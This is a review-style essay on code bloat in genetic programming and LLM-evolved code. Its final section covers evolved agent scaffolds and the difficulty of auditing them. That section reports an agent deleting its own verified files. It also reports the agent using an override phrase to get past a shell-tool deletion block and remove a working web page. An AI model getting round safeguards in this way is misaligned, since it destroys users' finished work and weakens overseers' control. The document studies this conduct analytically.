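| Brameier, spirals | 185 | 102 | 55% |
| Langdon, multiplexer, generation 400 | 15,495 | 111 | 0.7% |
| Langdon, multiplexer, generation 500 | 16,831 | 141 | 0.8% |

These shares aren't directly comparable. Brameier counted code as inert only if the backward pass could find it, so the true effective share in his programs is probably lower. Langdon also excluded the code beneath any node whose output is constant. His 64 tests cover every possible input to the multiplexer, so no untested input could make that code active.

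The size of the edits also affects how much code is inert. When Brameier let crossover exchange at most two instructions at a time on the hat-shaped surface, programs averaged 50 instructions and 63% of the code was effective. He suggests that smaller edits reduce the need for inert code as a buffer.

In the multiplexer runs, the inert share rose over time because the trees grew around a nearly unchanging core. Langdon found that the effective code looked much the same at generations 400 and 500. By generation 4,000, trees in the population ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet all their effective code fitted into 721 positions close to the root. Almost every program shared 82 of those nodes. Subtrees with constant output surrounded the core, and most of the tree lay beneath them. Langdon also checked whether the trees carried spare copies of the solution, which might have protected them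 in another way. For thousands of generations there was almost exactly one perfect subtree per program, so a reader would have had only one solution to find.

Langdon suggests that this kind of growth limits itself. Suppose a population of N trees has an average size of S nodes, of which c belong to the core. Each child receives one cut, which hits the core with probability c/S, so about N × c/S children per generation have their core cut. Once S exceeds N × c, that number falls below one, selection has almost nothing left to remove, and tree size starts to vary randomly. With 500 trees and a core of 497 nodes, the threshold is an average size of about 250,000 nodes.

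Langdon tested the idea with ten runs of 100,000 generations, with no size limit and a population of only 50, for which he expected a threshold near 25,000 nodes. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average tree was at most 6% as large as that run's peak. The median across the runs was 42,507 nodes. This supports a loose limit, although only two of the ten populations solved the task and Langdon had to assume the size of the core. A limit of tens of thousands of nodes does not help a human reader. On the curve-fitting task, *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* reports runs of up to a million generations and programs of almost 400 million instructions.

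Very long evolved programs can be more than a small working core surrounded by dead code. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs of up to 4 million instructions to predict a chaotic time series. The runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages, so not all of the programs' growth was bloat. Almost all the instructions moved information between registers without losing any. Such code may be harder to remove than a dead subtree because data the program needs could be passing through it.

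### Whether inert code does any good

The protection theory holds that inert code shields useful code from random edits. Brameier found that structurally inert code may also limit the growth of code that the backward pass can't remove. When he deleted all structurally inert instructions after each crossover, programs on the spirals task still grew almost to the limit of 200 instructions, and the backward pass could remove none of them. Under ordinary crossover, programs had only about 102 instructions that it couldn't remove. Brameier attributes the increase to code like lines 6 and 7 above, which is easy to produce on this task because the programs can use branches. On the hat-shaped surface, where such code is harder to produce, whole programs evolved with the deletions stayed shorter than the effective part of programs evolved with ordinary crossover.

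He concludes that inert code that is easy to remove replaces inert code that is hard to remove. He calls this an implicit parsimony pressure because it leaves the effective part of the program shorter. Similarly, in Luke's experiment with trees, unoptimised code grew when inviable code could not. For a readable result, it is therefore better to clean a copy of the final program than to clean the evolving population, at least when the edits are random.

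Inert code might also let a search build a piece of code that has no effect until a later edit connects it to the output. Brameier's results give little support to this. He ran a search by mutation and discarded every child whose only changes were to structurally inert code.

| Task | Length (effective), all children allowed | Error | Length (effective), such children discarded | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
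| Hat-shaped surface | 140 (60) | 3.5 | 41 (30) | 1.5 |
| Distance | 78 (32) | 6.5 | 25 (16) | 6.5 |
| Spirals | 128 (64) | 13.6 | 69 (62) | 13.1 |
| Three chains | 132 (57) | 15.5 | 80 (71) | 12.9 |

The programs became much shorter and the error didn't rise on any task. But when he discarded every child with an unchanged score, including those with changes to effective code, the error rose to 20.0 on the spirals and 24.6 on the three chains, another classification task. The search apparently benefited from harmless changes to working code, but little from changes to dead code. The effective code grew from 57 to 71 instructions on the three chains task, which fits the idea of implicit parsimony, but it shrank or barely changed on the other tasks.

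### Deep code that tests cannot see

Some code affects the values around it but almost never the final output. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured this on programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence. Langdon evolved populations of 50,000 trees for 1,000 generations and took one tree from each of ten runs, with sizes from 771 to 131,159 nodes. He then replaced each node's value with a random integer while the program ran and recorded whether the final answer changed on each of 20 tests. Of the 9,743,720 replacements, 99.7% left the answer unchanged. Adding 1 to the value, a much smaller change, gave nearly the same result.

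The few nodes that mattered were close to the root. Each extra level of nesting cut the chance that a disturbance would get through by between 18% and 28%, so only about 4% to 14% of disturbances survived ten levels. The amount of code that mattered had little to do with the size of the program. In the five of the ten programs that passed all the tests, the number of nodes where adding 1 changed any answer works out at between 17 and 58, and the smallest program had 58.

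Langdon traced where the disturbances stopped. Of those that stopped at the same place on all 20 tests, about a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's own earlier answers. This function takes an index and a default value, and returns the default if the index is out of range. If a disturbance changes one out-of-range index to another, the result stays the same.

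This is the same problem as line 8 of the example. Suppose part of a program computes an index of 25. That index is out of range in all 20 tests, so the code that computes it looks inert, but it comes into range once someone asks for the 27th Fibonacci number. Langdon calls this a two-edged sword because the robustness that protects a program from damage also hides its errors from tests. A fault deep in the code may have no visible effect until a customer runs into it.

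More tests may not solve the problem. *Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) reports that deep changes typically stay invisible even with many test cases. The problem also affects code that wasn't evolved. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (Langdon, 2024) describes random edits to an image-processing benchmark in C, where more than 53% of the edited versions compiled and gave identical output. Excluding errors that the software itself detected, almost no change more than 30 function calls deep affected the output, even when it had altered data or control flow. An edit can replace working code with something equivalent, so this result doesn't mean that half the benchmark does nothing. But if bloat makes programs deeper as well as longer, an auditor can rely less on tests and has to rely more on reading the code.

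### What remains after cleaning

Silva (2008) counts readability among the attractions of GP, since its solutions usually come in a format that users can understand and modify. Removing all the inert code from Langdon's example multiplexer program at generation 400 would have cut it from 15,495 nodes to 111, which a patient person could work through. But the task needs at most 25 nodes. The nine-node expression (a AND x) OR ((a NOR a) AND y) chooses between x and y according to a bit a, and nesting three of these choices gives the whole multiplexer. Even without its inert code, the evolved program is more than four times as long as this readable version. Nobody tested how long people would take to recognise what the evolved program does.

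Cleaned linear programs are also hard to read because the same register can hold different values at different points. In the example, r2 holds x² after line 1 and x² + x after line 4. Brameier gives a method for redrawing such a program as a graph, with one node per operation and arrows to the values it uses, which makes the dependencies visible.

Successive generations are also harder to compare than they look, because a small edit can activate or deactivate many earlier instructions, as Brameier notes. In the example, changing r2 to r3 in line 5 activates line 2, makes line 4 irrelevant, and changes the answer to x² − 6 for any x up to 1000. Someone reviewing a lineage should therefore remove the inactive code from both versions before comparing them, since a comparison of the raw programs would show only one changed character.

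Evolution can also produce something small that is still very hard to understand. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 block of cells with no clock or outside components. This is difficult because each cell reacts within nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals it has to time. A population of 50 circuits, each tested on the physical chip, produced a solution with no visible faults after about 4,100 generations.

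Thompson then tried to find out which parts the circuit needed. He first traced every path that led to the output, much as the backward pass does, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next he held cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one constant if that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no connected path to the output, so the tracing had wrongly marked them as irrelevant. One had an output that led nowhere, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

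The automatic test also missed some small effects of the ablation. Holding certain corner cells fixed one at a time did too little damage for it to detect, but holding all of them fixed did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional stray pulse.

The circuit's description had a fixed length of 1,800 bits, so it couldn't grow, and Thompson thought the circuit probably used much less silicon than a human design would. He also suggested that evolution may have favoured a small working core, because fewer working cells leave fewer places for a mutation to do harm. The circuit is hard to understand because its parts interact in ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show, not because of bloat. Engineers normally divide a design into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, so that they can reason about one part at a time.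 The fitness score depended only on the output voltage, so nothing kept the circuit within those restrictions.

The circuit also depended on conditions nobody had specified. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

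A deterministic program can't exploit the electrical quirks of a chip in this way, so Thompson's result doesn't show that evolved software often contains such hidden interactions. But the backward pass is reliable only if instructions affect one another solely through registers, and Brameier explicitly assumes that they have no side effects. Ordinary software breaks that assumption whenever two functions share a file or a global variable, or when one depends on how long the other takes. Agent scaffolds routinely break it, so tracing their visible connections isn't enough to show which code can be safely removed.

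## Does code also grow when a language model writes the mutations?

Code usually also grows when a language model writes the mutations, but in the searches researchers have measured so far, it grows far less than the trees Langdon measured. The causes are also partly different.

Most of the classical causes of code growth depend on random edits, so they are weaker when an LLM writes the mutations. Crossover bias arises when edits produce many tiny programs that don't work, but an LLM that has just read a working program is unlikely to return a single leaf. Inactive code also gives less protection, because an LLM chooses where to edit instead of hitting code at random. The drift argument depends on equally good programs being about equally likely to be written, and an LLM is much more likely to write some of them than others.

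Removal bias still applies when an LLM writes the mutations, though in a different form. Deleting code from a working program can easily break it, while adding code often does no harm. Suppose an LLM proposes ten edits that each add five lines and ten that each delete five, and that one of the additions and four of the deletions lower the score. If selection discards the damaged programs, nine longer ones and six shorter ones remain, and they are on average one line longer than their parents.

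An LLM can also add code with almost no risk of lowering the score. It keeps the old method, writes another one beside it, and has the program return the better result. If the program can score its own results and the evaluator ignores running time, the final score can't fall. The 456-line replacement for Prism's placement rule grew in much this way and contains many orderings and placement rules.

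Hitchhiking is also more plausible with an LLM, because an LLM often makes several changes in one rewrite and selection has to accept or reject them together. When Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits into their nine kinds, 67% fell into at least two. A useless helper function can therefore spread because it arrived with a useful fix. Hitchhiking couldn't explain why programs grow rather than shrink in classical GP, but it can explain growth if the edits themselves tend to add code.

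This tendency to lengthen code is the new cause of growth, and it appears in Price's equation as a positive operator term. The growth compounds, so if each rewrite makes a program 5% longer, the program is 1.34 times its original length after six rewrites and more than 11 times after 50, even if selection never favours length.

Training may explain why an LLM would add more code than it deletes. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that when developers train models on human preferences, much of the improvement in the reward comes from longer responses. It also describes a flaw that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones, in a popular reinforcement-learning method for problems with checkable answers. Neither finding concerns code quality, and the review reports no known direct measurement of whether models that reason at length also write longer code.

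### The operator without selection

Researchers can isolate an operator's effect by applying it repeatedly and keeping every result. When Langdon did this with crossover, tree sizes wandered up and down. The results with LLMs are different and depend heavily on the instruction.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran chains of 300 mutations in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. The language has 17 building blocks, such as IF, WHILE, IS_WALL and TURN_LEFT. At each step, the LLM received the current program, the language's rules and a one-line instruction to change the program. If the LLM returned a valid program, that became the next program in the chain.

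They counted how many different programs and how many different skeletons each chain visited. A skeleton keeps a program's shape and control flow but hides the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard to the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

The main experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. In 71% of them, the LLM produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program:

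| What the instruction asked for | Different programs | Different skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Random subtree mutation, the classical operator, visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain in the main experiment. An LLM can match that variety, but only a few of the 50 instructions came close, and similarly worded instructions gave very different results.

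The results also varied by model. Of the seven models Gurkan and colleagues tried, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. These comparisons rest on a single chain for each combination of model and instruction.

Gurkan and colleagues measured variety and didn't report program size. They also limited the random operator to trees of depth four, because unlimited growth would have inflated its count of different programs. So their comparison can't show which operator causes more bloat.

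All programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so an LLM chain that keeps returning to a few skeletons can't keep growing. With most instructions, the chains stopped producing new programs within 50 to 100 steps. They may have grown before then but can't have grown much afterwards, although chains with exploratory instructions could have continued to grow.

The LLM had little reason to write more code in this setting, because the language has no comments, variables or functions, and most of the instructions asked for a change without asking for an improvement. Java gives an LLM more ways to lengthen code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to refactor 230 short Java files for readability five times in a row, each time starting from the previous result. The files came from a teaching collection and already followed good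 practice.

The average file grew from 58 lines of code to over 73, levelling off from the third round. Some of the growth came from the LLM splitting code into more methods. The LLM left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the fifth. It also deleted nearly all the comments that shared a line with code. The experiment didn't test whether people understood the longer versions better.

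Code grew much more when the instructions were vaguer. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 data-science coding problems and then told them 11 times to improve or refine their previous answer. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 grew to more than 40 times its original number of lines, and code from GPT-OSS-20B to 34 times. Most correct answers appeared in the first round, and the pass rate often fell close to zero by the fourth.

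The design made this outcome more likely. After the first answer, the model saw only its latest code and the instruction, not the original problem, so it could not check what the code was for. Solutions to such problems are also often a few lines long, which makes a large relative increase easier to reach. Still, the growth was clearly useless, and it happened in 11 rewrites. An evolutionary search would have discarded most of these programs because they failed the tests.

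### Agents that extend their own code

Real software also grows because people want it to do more. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 programming problems, each given in three to eight stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages.

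At each stage, a coding agent receives the new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it in later stages. The agent never sees the tests. Each version becomes the starting point for the next regardless of quality, so there is no selection.

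Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function a mass:

*mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)*

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

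Suppose a program has five small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The small ones have a mass of 16 each and the large one has 72, so erosion is 72/152, or 0.47. A new feature needs four more decisions, which make the program longer wherever the agent puts them. If the agent adds them to the large function, which grows to a complexity of 16 and 49 lines, erosion rises to 112/192, or 0.58. If the agent puts them in a new function with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 72/172, or 0.42.

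Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Duplicated code nearly doubled, but the wasteful patterns hardly became more common.

For example, the main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the command-line options. The last version reads seven options with its own code and repeats the same pair of branches for each, although one short helper function could have handled them all.

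### How much the new requirements explain

A program that does more usually needs more code, so a rise in length alone would prove little. Erosion and verbosity partly avoid this problem because they are proportions, so a program could triple in length without changing either. But new features could still raise them, for instance if features become harder to keep separate as they accumulate.

People who maintain software face new requirements too, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 versions of each.

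| | Agents | Human projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Human projects became more verbose almost as often as the agents' programs did, but much more slowly. Taken at face value, the human rates would account for about a fifth of the rise in erosion in the agents' programs and 15% of the rise in verbosity.

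These fractions are rough because a step differs between the two groups. For an agent, a step adds a whole batch of features to a small, new program. For a human project, it runs from one sampled version to the next, which might take days or years, and the project may be so large that one change barely affects the average. Having people extend the same 36 programs would give a better baseline. But requirements can't explain the seven identical pairs of branches, and the difference in average levels is large. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

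An agent can lower measured erosion by splitting a large function into pieces that are no easier to follow. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents that received feedback on complexity wrote code with less measured erosion. But when the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models.

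In SlopCodeBench, agents told to avoid wasteful code wrote cleaner first versions, but quality generally still declined at about the same rate as without the instructions. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish under one such prompt. This pattern suggests that the decline comes more from how agents extend existing code than from how they write the first version.

Feedback on something other than structure can even make structure worse. When agents in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* received feedback only on test coverage, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose by an average of 0.057 across three models. An evolutionary search also gives the LLM a score that doesn't measure structure, and uses it to decide which programs to keep.

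### Adding selection

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, analysed searches in which LLMs wrote optimisation algorithms. There were three tasks: finding the lowest point of an unknown function, packing items into bins as they arrive, and guiding a search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Most of the searches used LLaMEA, a system that keeps one program and asks for one new version at a time. Others used Evolution of Heuristics, which keeps four programs and produces 20 new ones per round. The models on the first task were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old.

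The number of code tokens rose consistently in the LLaMEA searches, most of all with GPT-4o. To see whether the extra complexity helped, van Stein and colleagues correlated 26 features of each program's code with its score. More complex programs tended to score better on the first two tasks and worse on the route-finding task.

The positive correlations are weak evidence that complexity helped. Later programs in a working search tend to have higher scores, and in these searches they also tended to be longer, so length and score would rise together even if the extra code did nothing. The negative correlation is more informative because this effect would produce a positive one. On the route-finding task, one version of LLaMEA found a near-optimal program within its first 20 attempts and never improved on it, while programs from Evolution of Heuristics kept getting more complex. No feature of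 those programs correlated strongly with their scores.

The features that mattered also changed with the model. On the first task, deeper nesting was associated with better scores for GPT-4 Turbo and worse scores for GPT-4o, so a general rule that complexity helps or hurts would not hold even across these two models.

Pelleriti and colleagues collected the broadest data on newer systems, with 121 runs covering four search systems and five models. They compared the best program found so far with the seed, the program the search started from. On the six mathematical tasks, such as packing circles into a square, the median final program was 1.33 times as long as its seed and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the ten competitive programming tasks, both ratios stayed at about 1.0.

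Growth of 1.33 times over the median lineage of six ancestors is about 5% per rewrite. The number of constants, such as cooling rates and step sizes, grew faster than the number of lines, so the programs became denser in values that a reader can rarely check by reasoning alone.

The types of edit fit this pattern. Changing constants was the most common. Edits that added a new component beside the existing ones were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the best programs as among all edits. Pelleriti and colleagues do not name pruning, which removes a component, among the types overrepresented in that ancestry. But deletion can help. In one search for good point placements, the score rose after an LLM removed the program's entire final phase and adjusted some constants.

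Much of the editing made no lasting difference. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that an LLM added matched lines deleted from the same lineage, either in the same call or an earlier one. In one run, the line setting a cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared, came back within five iterations, then disappeared and came back again. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The 30% figure may overstate exact repetition because, according to an appendix, it also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

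This resembles the loops that Gurkan and colleagues found without selection. It limits growth, since the program doesn't get longer when an LLM deletes a line and later restores it. It also makes a lineage tedious to review, because a reader going through the edits one by one keeps seeing the same lines.

### Why the results differ

The measured growth ranges from none to fortyfold, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

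| What the LLM was working on | Selection | Length of the chain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutating small grid programs | no | 300 steps | few structures in most chains, size not reported |
| Making Java files readable | no | 5 rewrites | about 1.26 times the lines, then stable |
| Improving code, with no stated goal | no | 11 rewrites | up to 40 times the lines |
| Adding new features | no | 3 to 8 stages | more duplication and erosion |
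| Writing optimisation algorithms | yes | varied | rising token counts |
| Mathematical tasks | yes | 6 ancestors | 1.33 times the lines |
| Competitive programming tasks | yes | 4 ancestors | about the same number of lines |

Seed size explains part of the difference between the last two rows, because the competitive programming searches started from much larger programs. If an LLM adds 20 lines to a 60-line seed, the result is 1.33 times as long, but the same 20 lines make a 600-line seed only 1.03 times as long. A large seed may also already contain most of the components that would have to be added to a small one. The competitive programming lineages were also shorter, and half of the searches had found their best program before the midpoint of the run.

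The instruction matters most when there is no selection. An LLM told to make a small change tends to return to earlier versions of the code, and one told to improve the code without a criterion keeps adding to it. When the LLM had a clear goal, such as readability, the code grew quickly and then levelled off. The LLM in an evolutionary search usually has a clear goal too, because it sees the score, and selection removes rewrites whose additions break a working program.

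Run length is the biggest obstacle to a comparison with classical GP. The LLM lineages are only four to six ancestors long and end at the last improvement, whereas Langdon's trees kept growing long after their last improvement. Langdon also measured the average size of a whole population, whereas Pelleriti and colleagues followed the best program so far. That program changes only when the score improves, so its length stays constant when a search stalls, which is when GP populations bloat most visibly. Other programs in the archive could be growing without affecting the figure of 1.33.

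### Growth without benefit

Bloat is growth without a matching gain in fitness, and most of these experiments can't establish that. Gurkan and colleagues measured neither size nor fitness. SlopCodeBench changes the tests at every stage, so there is no constant score to compare with the growth. The data-science code grew fortyfold with no benefit, but that came from repeated prompting without selection. It shows how much the operator can inflate code, though an evolutionary search would have stopped most of that growth.

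On the mathematical tasks, a longer program replaced the best one only if it scored better, but the better score may not have required the extra code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants, using a standard optimisation method and 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. They could compare 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one case, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

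The search could therefore often have reached the same score without the late structural changes. That is close to bloat, but it doesn't show that the added code does nothing in the final program. To find out, someone would have to delete the lines a lineage gained and score the program again.

The score may also exaggerate the benefit. Contest problems have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which decide the final result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, three of the four systems improved their public score while their private score fell. These programs hardly grew, but on a task where programs do grow, the added code could raise the public score without raising the private one, and it would then count as bloat.

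The route-finding programs in Evolution of Heuristics are a better candidate for bloat, since they became more complex without a clear link to fitness. The most direct evidence comes from *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), where code grew excessively without bloat control and scores improved faster with it.

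## Do evolved agent scaffolds become harder to understand?

Scaffolds tend to grow as they evolve, partly because the search often starts from almost nothing. In the best-documented run, some behaviours also came to depend on code and instructions in several files, so a reader has to look in more places to work out what the agent will do. Some systems offset this by recording a reason for every edit, but their experiments scored the agents on tasks and didn't test whether people could follow the scaffolds.

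### What the search may change and keep

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit themselves, but later systems mostly use a separate LLM agent to edit the scaffold. Meta-Harness (Yoonho Lee et al., 2026) is one of the least restricted. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne et al., 2026) describes it as searching over complete scaffolds, using source code, scores and logs of earlier runs.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* divides the scaffold into seven kinds of file: the system prompt (instructions the model always receives), tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills (instructions the agent loads when it needs them), settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. In each round, the agent attempts each of 89 command-line tasks twice, and an LLM condenses the logs into reports. After the system undoes earlier edits whose predicted improvements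 didn't appear, another LLM agent reads the reports and edits the files.

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven kinds of file but evolves two variants in each round. In one variant the search may change only the parts that run as code, and in the other only the instructions and memory. The system then merges useful edits from both. It also rejects any edit that names a particular task or that takes effect only when words from that task appear. This rule is meant to stop the scaffold from overfitting, but it also leaves readers fewer special cases to learn.

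| System | Starting scaffold | What the search may edit | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | one agent with two tools | the agent's own code | every version that compiles and can still edit code |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | one shell tool, a short prompt | seven kinds of file | edits whose predicted fixes appear, and the best scaffold so far |
| HarnessCompass | one shell tool, a short prompt | the same seven kinds, in two groups | a merged scaffold, if the better variant beats the current one |
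| *HarnessX* | a handcrafted scaffold with tools for the benchmark | prompts, tools, settings, and small pieces of code that run at fixed points | edits that break no previously solved task |

None of these rules favours a shorter scaffold, unlike the constraints that Xia and colleagues add in RRSI. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the editing agent must also label each edit as new, an improvement or a rollback, and there is no label for tidying up.

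A scaffold that starts with one tool and a short prompt is almost certain to grow, because it has hardly anything to remove. Zhang and colleagues chose this minimal start so that every later component would be added and tested by the search. That makes it easier to tell which components helped. However, early growth is little evidence of whether the search favours larger scaffolds, since any useful scaffold would have to be larger than the first one.

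*HarnessX* starts from a working scaffold, which makes it a better place to look for unnecessary growth, but it counts edits rather than lines. In one run on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and reading files, the search accepted 11 changes to prompts, 7 to processing code, 7 to settings and 6 to tools. Those counts don't show whether the scaffold got longer, because an edit can also replace or delete something.

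### Ten rounds of patches

*Agentic Harness Engineering* reports a single run of ten rounds, lasting about 32 hours, in which the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. By the end, the shell tool had 1,364 lines of code, the system prompt had 79 lines of general rules, and the memory held 12 lessons. New middleware made the agent run a check before finishing. Most of the prompt came from a single 68-line addition after the first round. The four rounds that set a new best score each included two edits.

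One person could read all of this. Working out what it does takes more effort, as the rules for deleting files show. By round 4, the agent sometimes produced a correct file, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The search dealt with this in stages:

| Round | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The prompt and the shell tool's description tell the agent to leave its work alone after a successful final check. The shell tool also blocks commands that would delete files named in that check, unless the agent adds an override phrase. |
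| 6 | The block extends to scripts used in the check. New middleware looks for seven risky patterns in the command history and adds warnings to the tool's output. |
| 8 | The override no longer permits deleting protected files outside the temporary folder. Warnings now also appear in the model's next input. |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the agent can delete the file report.txt. Nothing in the first scaffold's code prevented it. After round 8, the answer depends on whether an earlier command met the tool's criteria for a final check, whether that check succeeded, and whether it named report.txt. The agent might be able to delete the file at one step and be blocked two steps later. The auditor can't learn this from the deletion command or from any single edit.

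*Agentic Harness Engineering* argues that separate files help because each pattern of failure then belongs to one kind of component. This example doesn't fit that well, since the rules for protecting finished work are spread across the prompt, the tool's description and the tool's code. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in production scaffolds.

The override also caused a failure that would have been hard to foresee from the edit that introduced it. It came with a requirement to check the work again, which sounds like a reasonable safeguard. In round 7, the agent set up a website, confirmed that it worked, and then used the override to delete the page to leave a clean repository. The test requested the page from outside and got an error. By then the overall success rate had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The editing agent kept the block and the override but added a restriction,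 and the rate rose to 77.0% in the next round.

So at least some of the growth was useful. A person could have made the same series of patches, and many human-written programs contain something similar. But an evolutionary search can add patches much faster, and in this run no person had to understand the existing ones before the search added another.

### How much of a scaffold the agent needs

*Agentic Harness Engineering* tested each evolved part by putting it into the original scaffold on its own. Memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2, while the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. The paper attributes this gap to the memory, middleware and prompt all pushing the agent to check its finished work, which wastes steps on repeated checks.

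On the 30 hardest tasks, the version with only the evolved memory succeeded 63.3% of the time and the complete scaffold 53.3%. That gap is equivalent to three tasks, so it could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show that the 79-line prompt is useless, because the prompt's rules depend partly on other evolved components that were missing from the original scaffold. A better test would be to remove the prompt from the complete scaffold and see whether the agent does worse.

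In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of removal to four existing scaffolds. They divide each scaffold by hand into modules, such as a tool together with its instructions. They switch off one module at a time and run the agent on a set of development tasks, usually 50. For each task, they compare the result with the median across all the versions that lack one module. If the agent does significantly worse without a module, they protect that module from removal.

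They remove the other modules starting with those that show the least sign of saving tokens. After about every three removals, they test the smaller scaffold on new tasks, usually with three attempts at each. For a scaffold with 27 modules, the first stage requires 27 versions, whereas testing every combination would require about 134 million.

| Scaffold | Tasks | Modules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
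| OpenHands | GAIA questions | 27 | 29.4% success when complete, 35.0% with 24 modules removed, 14.4% with all removed |
| PaperQA2 | questions about scientific papers | 18 | best when complete |
| LIFE-harness | airline and retail customer service | 48 for retail | with all modules removed, slightly worse on airline tasks and slightly better on retail |
| JIT agentfold | shopping | 23 | similar success at lower cost in several smaller versions |

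With all its modules removed, LIFE-harness still has the customer-service tools and the company's policy, while PaperQA2 is reduced to a single question to the model. This may explain part of the difference between them.

The rise from 29.4% to 35.0% in OpenHands is weak evidence that removing modules helped. The percentages fit 180 attempts, so the gain would be only ten successes, and 35.0% was the best result among several smaller versions. Results from a single attempt per task varied even more. In one such comparison on the retail tasks, LIFE-harness scored 67.5% when complete and 85.0% with every module removed, but the average over three attempts rose only slightly. It is safer to conclude that OpenHands could lose 24 modules without obvious harm. The fall from 35.0% to 14.4% when the last three modules were removed is much too large to dismiss in the same way.

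Some unnecessary modules still change what the agent does. In one shopping task, JIT agentfold had to find five items at the lowest total price. One module prompted the agent to look for cheaper alternatives. The agent already had the right items in its basket, but it made 26 more searches and looked up product details 26 times without changing its choice. Without the module, it bought the same items with 14 model calls instead of 43. An auditor reading the longer log would have to follow all the extra steps to learn that they made no difference.

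A module can also be unnecessary for one job and essential for another. OpenHands includes guidance on version control and on submitting code for review, neither of which helps much with GAIA questions. It also has a security policy and instructions for judging how risky an action is. Removing either would probably not change the score on a benchmark that grades only answers. This is the same problem as the untested "x > 1000" branch in the earlier examples.

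People built most of OpenHands and PaperQA2, while LIFE-harness comes from research on adapting scaffolds to recurring failures. The results therefore show that scaffolds can contain a lot of redundancy, but not that evolutionary selection causes it. To test that, researchers could apply the same method to early and late scaffolds from one lineage. If selection produces inert parts, the late scaffolds should have a larger share of modules that can be removed without harm.

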